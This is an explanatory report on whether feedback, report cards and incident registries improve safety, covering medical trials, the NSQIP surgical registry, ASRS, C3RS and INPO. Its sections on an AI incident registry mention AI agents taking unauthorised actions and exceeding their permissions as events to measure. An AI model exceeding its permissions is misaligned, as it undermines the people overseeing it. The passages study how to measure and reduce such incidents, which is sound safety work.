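Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested peer comparison on 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The clinicians were prescribing antibiotics for illnesses such as flu and acute bronchitis, against which the drugs usually do nothing. All of them received education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned practices to receive one or more of three interventions, or none, for 18 months:

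- Peer comparison was a monthly email that set a clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing beside the rates of the clinicians who did best.
- Accountable justification was a prompt in the patient's electronic record that asked the clinician to write down a reason for the antibiotic.
- Suggested alternatives was a prompt that listed other treatments.

Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the controls. It fell significantly further with peer comparison and with accountable justification. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, then followed the clinicians for a year after the interventions had stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the follow-up, gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

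| Group | When the interventions stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After a year, only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the controls, though the raw gap had narrowed from 9.4 points to 5.5. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians soon notice when a prompt disappears from their screens, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves as professionals.

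In other trials, the effect faded after the intervention ended. Linder and colleagues mention an earlier study of audit and feedback in which prescribing returned to its old level once the feedback stopped. *Analysis of Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 28 practices for 14 months after a programme of education and peer comparison, and found that prescribing was higher than it had been during the programme. A registry that sends results every year avoids some of this problem, but a single comparison may not change habits permanently.

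A pilot trial of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why a control group is essential. The antibiotic prescribing rate for illnesses that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but clinicians improved whether or not they received peer comparison, and none of the three interventions had a significant effect on this rate. Without a control group, the fall could have been credited to peer comparison. All the clinicians had completed an educational module and were taking part in a study, either of which could have contributed to the fall.

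### Public report cards

The antibiotic emails went privately to each clinician. A registry could apply more pressure by publishing its members' results. *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) tested public reporting on hospitals in Ontario. All 86 eligible hospital groups agreed to take part. Nurses employed by the researchers examined patient records and scored each hospital group on 12 recommended practices for heart attacks and 6 for heart failure. The researchers published the scores of 44 randomly chosen hospital groups in January 2004, and news coverage reached an estimated 12 million Canadians. The other 42 got their results in September 2005, after the period used to measure the effect.

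Publication made little difference to the overall scores. Hospitals in the early group improved 1.5 points more than the others on heart attack care (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1) and 0.6 points more on heart failure care (−4.5 to 5.7). Two of the 18 practices improved significantly more in the early group, and chance alone would produce about one.

In a survey, 73.2% of the early hospitals said they had started at least one project to improve heart attack care in response to the report card. So did 46.7% of the hospitals still waiting for their own results, some of which had evidently acted on news of other hospitals' scores. This would have narrowed the difference between the groups. The early hospitals worked on different things, so a real gain in one practice at one hospital might not show up in the average. The data were also old, since the scores published in 2004 described patients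 treated between 1999 and 2001.

Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell from 11.7% to 9.8% in the early hospitals and stayed at 12.2% in the others. After adjustment for earlier death rates, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, barely significant (P = 0.045). Deaths were also one of many secondary outcomes. Tu and colleagues accept that the difference may be due to chance but suggest that many local changes could together have lowered deaths. For example, ten early hospitals began letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist. But the trial's measure of that practice rose by about 20 points in the early hospitals and about 18 in the others, and these increases are too similar to explain the difference in deaths.

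The early hospitals received their results privately three months before publication, while the controls had neither private nor public results of their own, so the trial did not compare public feedback with confidential feedback. A private report followed by large-scale publicity did not produce a clear average improvement. That weakens the case for giving up confidentiality to put members under pressure.

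### Applying the trials to AI incidents

These trials mostly concern routine clinical tasks with an agreed right answer. A neonatal unit that learns it gives surfactant late, for example, knows to give it earlier. An AI developer could learn that its agents exceed their permissions twice as often as a rival's without learning why. The cause might be how it trained the model, which passwords the agents can reach or what tasks customers give them, and the rival may not know why its own agents do better. Action plans make feedback more effective in medicine, but the developer would have few specific steps to put in one.

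Improvement is also hard to detect when events are rare. Suppose that agents take unauthorised actions in 7 of every 10,000 sessions and that feedback reduces this to 5. Researchers would need to review about 235,000 sessions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if all sessions were independent. They would need only about 1,000 cases in each group to detect a rise from 60% to 66% in a common practice.

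Sessions from the same developer are not independent, and neither were babies in the same unit. Horbar and colleagues measured how alike a unit's cases were on a scale from 0 to 1, and for surfactant in the delivery room the figure was 0.31. With an average of 53 babies per unit, the standard correction is

1 + (53 − 1) × 0.31 ≈ 17,

which means that the trial's 6,039 babies provided roughly as much information about this practice as 350 unrelated babies would have. The number of units therefore mattered far more than the number of babies. A registry with six AI developers has the same problem in an extreme form. If it gave peer comparisons to three of them at random, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if those three ended up with the three best records, this would happen one time in 20 with feedback that did nothing, and no ranking could provide stronger evidence.

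Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising teams or products within each developer. This would test feedback to teams, as most of the medical trials tested feedback to clinicians, but it would not show how a company's leaders respond to a poor result for the whole company.

The data in a voluntary registry may also be less trustworthy. Tu and colleagues sent their own nurses to collect the data because hospitals had manipulated the figures in some other report card schemes. A registry that relies on what its members submit has no such check, and peer pressure gives members a reason to make their records look better than they are.

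Most of the trials also studied volunteers. In the Vermont Oxford trial, 114 of the 178 eligible units enrolled, though they resembled the units that did not enrol. Linder and colleagues note that their clinicians volunteered from selected clinics. Volunteers may respond unusually well, as the economist Hunt Allcott found when he compared early and later sites of an energy-saving programme. The Ontario trial largely avoided this problem because every eligible hospital joined, and had one of the weaker effects on practice.

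None of these trials tested whether a warning about an unfamiliar hazard helps the next organisation avoid it, which is the main purpose of an event-reporting system. They also did not compare registry members with non-members, so evidence on the effects of membership has to come from non-randomised studies, such as those of the surgical registry NSQIP.

The medical results apply most directly to routine precautions that AI developers already agree on. A registry could measure how often each team gives its agents only the access they need, or how quickly staff review a safeguard's alarms. These events happen often enough to compare teams, and a team with a poor score would know what to change. But better scores would be evidence of greater safety only if someone had shown that the precautions reduce harm, and the history of beta-blockers before bypass surgery is a reason to keep checking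 that they do.

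## Comparisons of hospitals that joined a registry with hospitals that did not

Most American hospitals that join the surgical registry NSQIP have fewer complications a few years later, but two large studies published in 2015 found that hospitals outside the registry improved about as much. The evidence of benefit is better for registries whose members also work together to change their practices.

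### How NSQIP works

The American College of Surgeons runs an outcome registry called the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP). More than 700 hospitals take part voluntarily, according to Kaiser Permanente. Hospitals pay to participate, and American Medical News (2009) put the cost at $35,000 a year. Each hospital also had to train someone to review its surgical records.

According to *Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment* (Montroy, Breau and colleagues, 2016), these reviewers enter up to 135 items for each patient, covering earlier illnesses, the operation, and any death or complication in the next 30 days. Following patients for 30 days is laborious, but more than half of complications appear after the patient has gone home. Most hospitals that perform more than 1,680 operations a year submit the first 40 eligible cases in every eight-day period, while smaller hospitals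 usually submit all their eligible cases. This rule limits the work at each larger hospital to about 1,800 cases a year and makes it hard for a hospital to submit only its successes.

Twice a year each hospital receives a confidential report. It shows the hospital's observed and expected numbers of deaths and complications, and which tenth of the ranking it falls into. Other hospitals' results appear without names. In the reports that Cook County Health (2024) receives for its Chicago hospital, a red H marks results significantly worse than expected and a green L marks results significantly better. The American College of Surgeons publicly commends its best performers, so confidentiality mostly protects hospitals that perform less well.

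NSQIP also audits its members, and in 2008 its auditors agreed with the hospitals' reviewers on 98.4% of the data. The auditors investigate hospitals with suspiciously good results, and in at least one such audit they found that staff had exaggerated how ill patients were and played down complications.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) started the programme in its own hospitals in 1994 to find out why patients were dying after surgery. Across more than 400,000 VA operations between 1991 and 1997, deaths within 30 days fell by 9% and complications by 30%. *The National Surgery Quality Improvement Project*, a later study at a single hospital, cites reductions of up to 27% in deaths and 45% in complications.

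These figures supported offering the programme to private hospitals, but they don't show that it caused the improvement. Every VA hospital took part, so there were none left to compare them with, and the 1991–1997 period starts three years before the official launch. The VA also owns its hospitals and can order a failing one to change, whereas the College can only send a private hospital its results.

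### Improvement among members

*Does Surgical Quality Improve in the American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* (Hall, Hamilton and colleagues, 2009) followed 118 private-sector hospitals in the program (NSQIP) from 2006 to 2007. Risk-adjusted death rates improved at 66% of the hospitals and complication rates at 82%. Chance alone would have produced an improvement at about half. The researchers used the same risk adjustment for both years, so an improvement shared by all members would still show. They estimated that 183 hospitals avoided about 9,600 complications in 2007, or 52 each, and that the true total could be five to ten times higher because NSQIP samples only some operations.

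Changes in patients' recorded risk contributed a good deal to this result. Members may have been operating on sicker patients, but recording existing illnesses more thoroughly would also have made their adjusted results look better.

*Improved surgical outcomes for ACS NSQIP hospitals over time* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) covered a longer period, from 2006 to 2013. Death rates tended to fall at 62% of hospitals and complication rates at 70%. Among hospitals that had been members for at least three years, the shares were 69% and 79%. Cohen and colleagues estimated that deaths at these hospitals fell by 0.8% a year and complications by 3.1% a year, a rate that would reduce complications by about 15% in five years.

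A study of NSQIP concluded that hospitals improve more the longer they stay in the programme. This pattern has at least two other explanations. Hospitals that got little from NSQIP may have left, so the long-standing members were the ones it suited. A trend is also easier to see over more years. If every hospital were improving at the same slow rate, chance would hide the improvement more often at those with only two or three years of data.

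Neither study had a control group, and both relied on the registry's own data. Clifford Ko, a surgeon who helped run NSQIP, co-wrote both.

### Regression to the mean

Hall and colleagues found that the hospitals with the worst results at the start tended to improve most. Bad results might have spurred these hospitals to act, but the same pattern would appear if results depended partly on luck, an effect called regression to the mean.

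If 100 equally safe hospitals each submit 400 operations a year and the true complication rate is 5%, each hospital has 20 complications on average, but some have more and some have fewer by chance. In the first year, the unluckiest ten have about 28 complications each, a rate of 6.9%. The next year they average 20. Their complications have apparently fallen by more than a quarter, although nobody has done anything differently. Meanwhile, the rate at the luckiest ten rises from about 3.1% to 5%.

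Hall and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.83 between a hospital's starting death ratio and its later improvement, and one of 0.65 for complications. Luck alone can produce similar correlations. If hospitals did not differ and each year's results were independent random draws with the same spread, the correlation between the starting result and the improvement would be about 0.71. The reported correlations therefore can't show that poor performers responded to their reports.

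Regression to the mean doesn't explain everything that Hall and colleagues found. In a group of hospitals, the lucky ones getting worse should roughly cancel out the unlucky ones getting better, but most of these hospitals improved, including many that had started with good results. Regression to the mean could explain the overall improvement only if hospitals tended to join after bad years. A simpler possibility is that surgery was getting safer everywhere, and testing that requires a comparison with hospitals that did not join.

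### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that complication rates change as follows in the years before and after one group of hospitals joins a registry:

| Hospitals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5.0% | 4.0% | −1.0 points |
| Non-members | 5.2% | 4.2% | −1.0 points |

Complications fell by a fifth at member hospitals after they joined, but they fell just as much at non-members. Members ended with a lower rate, 4.0% against 4.2%, but their rate was already lower before they joined. A study of members alone would miss the improvement at non-members, and a study that compared the two groups only at the end would miss the earlier difference. The results of either study would be accurate and could persuade a hospital to pay the fee.

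The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members:

(4.0 − 5.0) − (4.2 − 5.2) = −1.0 − (−1.0) = 0.

The estimated effect of joining is therefore zero.

Some published comparisons measure outcomes only after hospitals have joined. HealthExec's *Surgical patients at ACS NSQIP hospitals show lower mortality rates* describes a California study that found significantly lower death rates at member hospitals than at non-members, at 30 days and at one year. A senior author saw this as a clear difference between the two groups in quality improvement. But as reported, the study did not establish whether the members had been safer before they joined.

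Difference-in-differences assumes that without the registry, members would have followed the same trend as non-members. If the hospitals that joined already had better management and were improving faster, the estimate would wrongly attribute their progress to the registry. The estimate could also miss a real benefit. If the members in the table had already made the easy improvements and would have reached only 4.5% on their own, the registry would have prevented 0.5 complications per 100 operations, but the estimate would still be zero. A benefit would also be hidden if non-members copied what members had learned.

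### The two studies of 2015

In February 2015, the medical journal *JAMA* published two studies that used this method. *Association of Hospital Participation in a Surgical Outcomes Monitoring Program* (Etzioni, Wasif and colleagues, 2015) analysed 345,357 hospital stays for planned general and vascular surgery at 113 academic hospitals between January 2009 and July 2013. Half of the stays were at NSQIP member hospitals. Etzioni told the Mayo Clinic that his team wanted to know whether members improved differently over time, not whether they started with better results.

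Hospitals in NSQIP didn't improve detectably faster than non-members. The odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups, were 1.00 for any complication (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03), 0.98 for serious complications (0.94 to 1.03) and 1.04 for death (0.94 to 1.14). However, when a hospital joined or left NSQIP during the study, the researchers excluded its later cases. They therefore compared established members with non-members, and would have missed a one-off gain in the year after joining. All 113 hospitals also supplied data to the same academic consortium, so the non-members were already sharing some information about their results.

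The other study, led by the vascular surgeon Nicholas Osborne, did compare each member hospital's results before joining with its results one, two and three years afterwards, allowing for trends already under way. His team matched 263 members with 526 similar non-members and examined 1,226,479 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2003 and 2012. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance for most Americans over 65.

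There was no statistically significant improvement in any of the three years. By the third year, the relative risk was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) for death within 30 days, 0.96 (0.91 to 1.00) for a serious complication, 0.97 for repeat operations and 0.99 for readmissions. Medicare's average payment per patient differed by $40, well within the range of chance.

The unadjusted death rates are similar to those in the invented example. They fell from 4.6% to 4.2% among members and from 4.9% to 4.6% among non-members, according to MDedge's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements*. In The University Record's *Issuing hospital ‘report cards’ had no impact on surgical outcomes*, Osborne accepted that members were improving but pointed out that non-members were too. The 2015 studies therefore cast doubt on whether NSQIP caused the improvement that Hall and colleagues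 found in most members, but not on the improvement itself.

Joining may still have had a modest benefit. Cohen and colleagues reported a fall in deaths of 0.8% a year, which comes to about 2.4% over three years, and Osborne's study was not precise enough to distinguish an effect that small from zero. But its confidence intervals make it unlikely that joining reduced serious complications by more than about 9% or deaths by more than about 11%, far less than the 27% fall in deaths that advocates of the programme had cited.

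### Billing data and averages

The American College of Surgeons replied on the day of publication. In its *ACS Statement On Surgical Quality And Readmissions Studies* (2015), it objected that both studies used hospital billing codes, which are unreliable records of complications. It cited a comparison in which NSQIP's reviewers found 61% more complications and 97% more surgical wound infections than claims data did. The claims data in that comparison came from the same consortium that supplied Etzioni and colleagues.

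Billing codes miss complications at non-member hospitals too, so the missing complications would not necessarily bias the results. They would be a bigger problem if joining NSQIP made hospitals better at coding, because more complete billing records could hide a real fall in complications.

This objection doesn't apply to deaths, which are much harder to overlook. Neither study found that death rates fell faster at member hospitals. But deaths after routine surgery are rare, so a registry could prevent many infections before it had a noticeable effect on mortality.

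The College also complained that the studies combined many kinds of complication, whereas hospitals usually tackle one at a time. If infections make up a fifth of a hospital's complications and it cuts them by a quarter, its total falls by only 5%. When hospitals work on different problems, as they did in the Ontario trial of public report cards, a study of the overall average could easily miss what each achieved. The criticism is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the College. Some of its hundreds of members will always be able to point to a complication that has become rarer, and without controls nobody can tell which of these successes are due to chance.

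### Joining and acting

Another reply is that a hospital can join NSQIP and then do nothing with its reports. Ko told American Medical News in 2009, years before the *JAMA* studies, that just paying to join would not work as well as joining and actively trying to improve. Donald Berwick, a prominent advocate of healthcare improvement, took a similar view in an editorial published with the two studies. He thought it implausible that knowing one's results is useless. According to MDedge, he explained that this feedback is necessary but not sufficient, because many American hospitals lacked the skills to act on it.

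Montroy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reports from the effect of acting on them. They pooled 11 before-and-after studies covering 35 hospitals. The risk of superficial wound infections fell by 19% in hospitals that only monitored their reports, and by 45% in those that also introduced a specific programme against infections, such as keeping patients warm during surgery and timing antibiotics properly. Deeper infections near the organs fell by 40%, but only in hospitals with such a programme.

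The contrast between specific programmes and reports alone is probably exaggerated. Hospitals that failed to reduce infections had little reason to publish, as Montroy and colleagues acknowledge. The hospitals also chose their targets from their own reports, and a hospital's worst result tends to improve anyway through regression to the mean. The evidence on specific programmes came from nine single-hospital studies. The evidence on reports alone came from groups of hospitals in Tennessee and Michigan that were already working together, so it doesn't show what happens when a hospital gets a report and works on its own.

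### Registries that add joint work

The Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group is a voluntary group of heart surgeons and other hospital staff in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. In 1990 and 1991 its surgeons received their own results, trained in quality improvement and visited one another's hospitals to watch colleagues work. O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1996 that 74 fewer patients than expected had died after bypass surgery since then, a reduction of 24%. However, the study had no control group outside the region, and William Ghali and colleagues found in 1997 that deaths after bypass surgery had also fallen substantially in Massachusetts, which had no such programme.

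*Accelerating the pace of surgical quality improvement* (2010) offers a better comparison, between 16 hospitals in the Michigan Surgical Quality Collaborative and 126 NSQIP members elsewhere. The Michigan hospitals met every quarter to discuss their results, identify the best practices and work out why changes had stalled. Over three years their complication rate fell from 10.7% to 9.7%, while the rate in the other hospitals stayed at 12.4%. Both groups had NSQIP's data, so the Michigan hospitals' joint work could explain the difference. But the Michigan hospitals started with a lower rate and a larger share of them were community hospitals, so the two groups might have diverged anyway. The lack of change in the other hospitals is also hard to reconcile with the widespread improvement that Hall and colleagues found among NSQIP members.

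A study of 2.37 million trauma patients treated between 2009 and 2015 compared 98 hospitals that received the College's trauma reports, 23 Michigan hospitals that combined reports with joint work, and 429 hospitals that did neither. The odds of a major complication fell 11% further in the Michigan hospitals than in those outside both programmes, and 12% further than in those with reports alone. The largest improvement was in blood clots, which the Michigan group had targeted.

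For death or discharge to a hospice, however, reports alone seemed to help almost as much. The odds fell 10% further with reports alone than with neither, and 12% further in Michigan. This is the best evidence in favour of simple reporting, though it conflicts with the surgical results. An earlier, smaller study estimated an effect of about the same size. *Effectiveness of Nonpublic Report Cards for Reducing Trauma Mortality* (Glance, Osler and colleagues, 2014) examined 44 hospitals that began to receive confidential reports on trauma deaths, and estimated an 11% reduction in the odds of death. It concluded that the reports did not reduce mortality, but the confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 16% increase, which means only that the estimated reduction could have been due to chance.

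### Evidence since 2020

Illinois hospitals have since tested a more elaborate version of joint work. *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)* describes a collaborative that 56 hospitals formed in 2014, with 21 kinds of support, including mentors and coaches, training, reports on individual surgeons, statewide projects, and bonus payments for improvement. In an evaluation published in 2023, researchers compared 48 of these hospitals with other NSQIP members. By the third year, deaths and serious complications had fallen by 25.0% in the Illinois hospitals and 7.8% in the others.

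The adjusted difference was much smaller. Difference-in-differences gave an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.90 to 0.99), or about 6% lower odds of death or serious complications. Separate estimates for blood clots, wound infections and complications overall also favoured Illinois, but none was statistically significant. Some hospitals were also new to the NSQIP registry. Cook County Health, for example, enrolled its Chicago hospital in the registry and the collaborative together in September 2014. For such hospitals, the study can't separate the effect of working together from the effect of joining the registry. It also can't show which of the 21 kinds of support mattered. If only two or three did, other states could get the same result much more cheaply.

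Broader research on registries has added little to this. *Which strategies support the effective use of clinical practice guidelines*, a systematic review from 2022, found 15 articles on how health services use registry data. Four were before-and-after studies, and the rest were surveys, interviews and case studies. The reviewers had limited confidence in their findings. In a Dutch survey of five registries, *The use of outcome data from quality registries to learn and improve*, hospital departments reported using their results to improve care but did not always monitor them regularly.

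Collaboratives also seem hard to start or sustain. *Characterizing Active Statewide Surgical Quality Collaboratives Across the United States* counted ten active ones in January 2026, all of which began between 2003 and 2017.

### Implications for an AI registry

Researchers could test NSQIP because Medicare and an academic consortium held records on both members and non-members. AI developers mostly keep their incident records internal, so there may be no comparable data on a developer that stays out of a registry. If all the leading developers join, there will be no similar non-members to serve as controls.

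A registry could partly avoid this problem by collecting data before it offers any help. For example, developers could submit a year of records on how often their coding agents exceed their permissions. The registry could then start joint work on coding agents and wait until the following year to include customer-service agents. If unauthorised actions fell faster among the coding agents, that would be some evidence that the joint work had helped, provided the two kinds of agent had followed similar trends before it began. Developers would also have to keep their definitions and monitoring unchanged.

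## Case histories from aviation, rail, nuclear power and hospitals

Most of the evidence about event-reporting systems comes from case histories, because researchers can rarely compare participants with non-participants as they could for hospitals in and outside NSQIP. ASRS, for example, has been open to every American pilot since 1976, so there is no similar group of pilots who lacked it. The case histories show that registries reveal real hazards and that people sometimes remove them, but they seldom show how many accidents this prevented. The nuclear power scheme put the most pressure on its members and was also the least voluntary.

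### How a crash near Dulles led to ASRS

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport through cloud when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), investigators blamed the early descent on confusing air traffic terminology and a chart that did not show the altitude restrictions clearly.

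Six weeks before the crash, a United crew narrowly missed the same mountain and reported the ambiguous chart through their airline's new internal programme, which let crews report anonymously. The FAA also learned of the hazard before the crash, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines in time.

The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in May 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Reynard, then director of ASRS, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about a regulator collecting such sensitive information, despite the promise. NASA took over collecting the reports, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

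### Protection for people who report

A pilot who reports a mistake to ASRS gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Reynard calls this use immunity. Second, the pilot may escape a penalty even if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, which Reynard calls transactional immunity. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

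- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have become aware of it.

Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude, and a controller notices and tells the FAA. If she reported the mistake to NASA in time, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence. It can still find that she broke a rule, and this finding will disqualify her from another waiver for five years. Her proof that she reported is a strip from the report form, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to her without keeping a copy. If the controller had not noticed, the FAA could not have learned of the mistake from her report.

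Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports, with the names still attached, to the FAA and to accident investigators or the Department of Justice. ASRS therefore collects many confidential reports of near misses, while official investigators handle the worst events.

The penalty waiver was controversial from the start. The FAA narrowed it in July 1979, and Reynard thinks keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thinks a registry might work without a penalty waiver, but not without a guarantee that nobody will use the reports against the people who wrote them. That guarantee seems to have held, since the FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

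Because these rules protect individuals' licences, the willingness of pilots to report does not show that companies would respond to the same offer.

### What ASRS counts

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually receives over 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most reports now come through airlines, which forward them from their own reporting programmes. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing to justify continuing the collection, estimated that ASRS would receive about 126,000 reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them. The volume therefore depends heavily on how many airlines choose to forward reports and how many they send.

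The mix of reporters has also changed. In March 1996, cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and everyone else outside the main groups sent a total of 33 reports. In February 2026, flight attendants alone sent 1,302. The increase reflects changes in reporting rather than a 40-fold rise in danger. NASA announced in 1996 that it wanted more reports from cabin and maintenance staff, and it has since made reporting much easier by accepting reports online and from airlines.

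Air traffic controllers' share of reports jumped from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The number of reports they filed directly then fell sharply as a separate programme took their reports instead.

NASA described a surge in reports in 2023 as a positive sign about safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but NASA was comparing the number with that of the pandemic year of 2020, and the final total for 2023 was slightly lower than the total for 2019.

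NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them as one. ASRS also does not check what reporters tell it, and Reynard explains that its analysts may not contact anyone but the reporter to confirm or refute an account. Honest reporters also make mistakes. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements.

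Researchers who use the public database work with an even narrower selection, because it includes fewer than 20% of submitted reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Analysts choose the reports that seem most worth studying. This is a sensible way to find hazards, but a rise in one type of event in the database could reflect a change in what pilots experienced, what they reported or what the analysts found interesting.

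### What followed the alerts

Many of the organisations that ASRS alerts to a hazard don't reply. ASRS issued about 1,800 alert messages between 1999 and 2006 and received responses to between 24% and 36% of them a year, according to NASA. Recipients other than manufacturers replied more often, to between 32% and 82% of messages. The share of hazards removed could be higher or lower than the response rate, because some organisations may fix a problem without replying and others may reply without committing to a fix.

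The best-documented successes are small. In one, a pilot reported that a slab of concrete beside a runway looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. According to NASA, the airport replied that it could not remove the slab because it was part of a tunnel, so it had to rely on paint to warn pilots off. This report probably led to the enlarged X at Los Angeles airport. In another case, from 2023, pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. After an ASRS notice, the FAA told NASA that it expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

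These two responses are good evidence that ASRS can get things changed, because each followed a notice about a specific hazard. A third case that NASA lists as a success is less convincing, because Charlotte airport might have acted without ASRS. Crews there had received confusing taxi instructions, and ASRS sent out a notice. The FAA replied that the airport already knew about the problem, had traced it to a controller's mistake and was working with its controllers to prevent another.

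NASA also credits ASRS with a part in several much larger changes. These include crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information and question one another's decisions, and the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. NASA traces the beginnings of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, to ASRS as well.

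It is much harder to say how many of these changes would have happened without ASRS. Crash investigations had pointed to distraction and poor teamwork in the cockpit, and Congress required airliners to carry TCAS after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. ASRS reports may have helped by showing that the problems behind the crashes were common. Reynard says people often asked ASRS for data to support safety improvements that were close to acceptance but needed more backing.

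NASA wrote in 1996 that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt", but in 2026 it acknowledged that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better aircraft, simulators and regulation all contributed. After the Dulles crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground, so any later drop in such crashes can't be credited to ASRS alone. There is a good case that ASRS uncovered hazards and prompted some specific repairs. It plausibly prevented crashes too, but that effect has not been measured.

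### Rail: a registry that employers can keep out of

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) applies the ASRS model to American railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates them, began testing it in 2007, and NASA now runs it. It protects reporters from federal penalties and from discipline by their employer. Because employers must consent to the second protection, train drivers can use C3RS only if their railroad has signed an agreement with the FRA, whereas pilots can report to ASRS without their employer's consent.

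C3RS also does more with its reports than ASRS can. At each participating railroad, a team of managers, union representatives and FRA staff reviews the reports after NASA has removed the names, looks for causes and recommends changes. Because the team includes managers, at least some of its members have the authority to deal with the hazards they discuss.

The FRA paid for evaluations of the early sites. At one of them, the number of rail cars moved between incidents rose by 31% in the first few years. This measure accounts for the number of cars moved, so it is more informative than a count of reports. Evaluators also found better relations between workers and managers, and less use of discipline. But the site had volunteered for C3RS, so its managers and unions may have been unusually ready to cooperate, and other safety measures may have been under way at the same time. The evaluation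 suggests that local teams can make useful changes, but it can't show how much of the 31% increase was due to them.

The limits of voluntary membership became obvious after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. None of the seven largest freight railroads belonged to C3RS at the time, although Union Pacific had taken part in the original trial. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg urged them to join, and within weeks all seven said they would.

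The railroads and unions then argued over whether railroads could punish workers who kept reporting the same dangerous mistake. The unions feared that allowing this would discourage reporting. The railroads had a reasonable concern, since a driver who passes a red signal three times is a hazard whether or not he reports it. ASRS handles a similar problem by denying the penalty waiver to anyone with a recent violation, though the FAA still can't use the report itself as evidence.

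All seven railroads promised to join under public pressure after a disaster, but by the spring of 2024, a year later, only two had done so, both with pilots that covered a small fraction of their staff. Norfolk Southern signed up first, in January 2024, with a pilot for about 1,000 engineers and conductors at three locations. BNSF followed with a pilot for about 650 dispatchers.

NASA was still operating C3RS in April 2026, but on a much smaller scale than ASRS. In its 2025 filing, NASA estimated that C3RS would receive about 4,000 reports a year, none of them from railroads forwarding their own records. It estimated that processing would cost roughly $3 million a year for each system, which works out to about $24 per ASRS report and $750 per C3RS report. Some costs of running a registry are fixed, so a registry with few members may look expensive per report.

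Full membership in C3RS might not have prevented the derailment at East Palestine. Investigators traced it to an overheated wheel bearing, and the railroad relied on trackside sensors to detect overheating. A worker could have warned that trains were passing the sensors with hot bearings, or that the sensors were too far apart, but only after noticing the problem. C3RS is better suited to mistakes and near misses that the people involved can recognise.

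### Nuclear power: peer review with force behind it

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, like the one at Dulles, had a precedent. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open in 1977. Their reactor was running at low power, and they recovered without damaging it. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

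By the end of 1979, the nuclear power industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the classic account of INPO, takes its title from the companies' dependence on one another. After Three Mile Island, their executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so well-run companies had a strong reason to care about badly run ones. This is an extreme case of how a shared reputation can lead firms to help their rivals.

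INPO collects and analyses reports of events at its members' plants and sends out recommendations. About every two years, it also sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to spend roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, examines records, questions managers and checks whether the plant has acted on INPO's earlier recommendations. ASRS has no such check and often doesn't learn what happened after it sent an alert.

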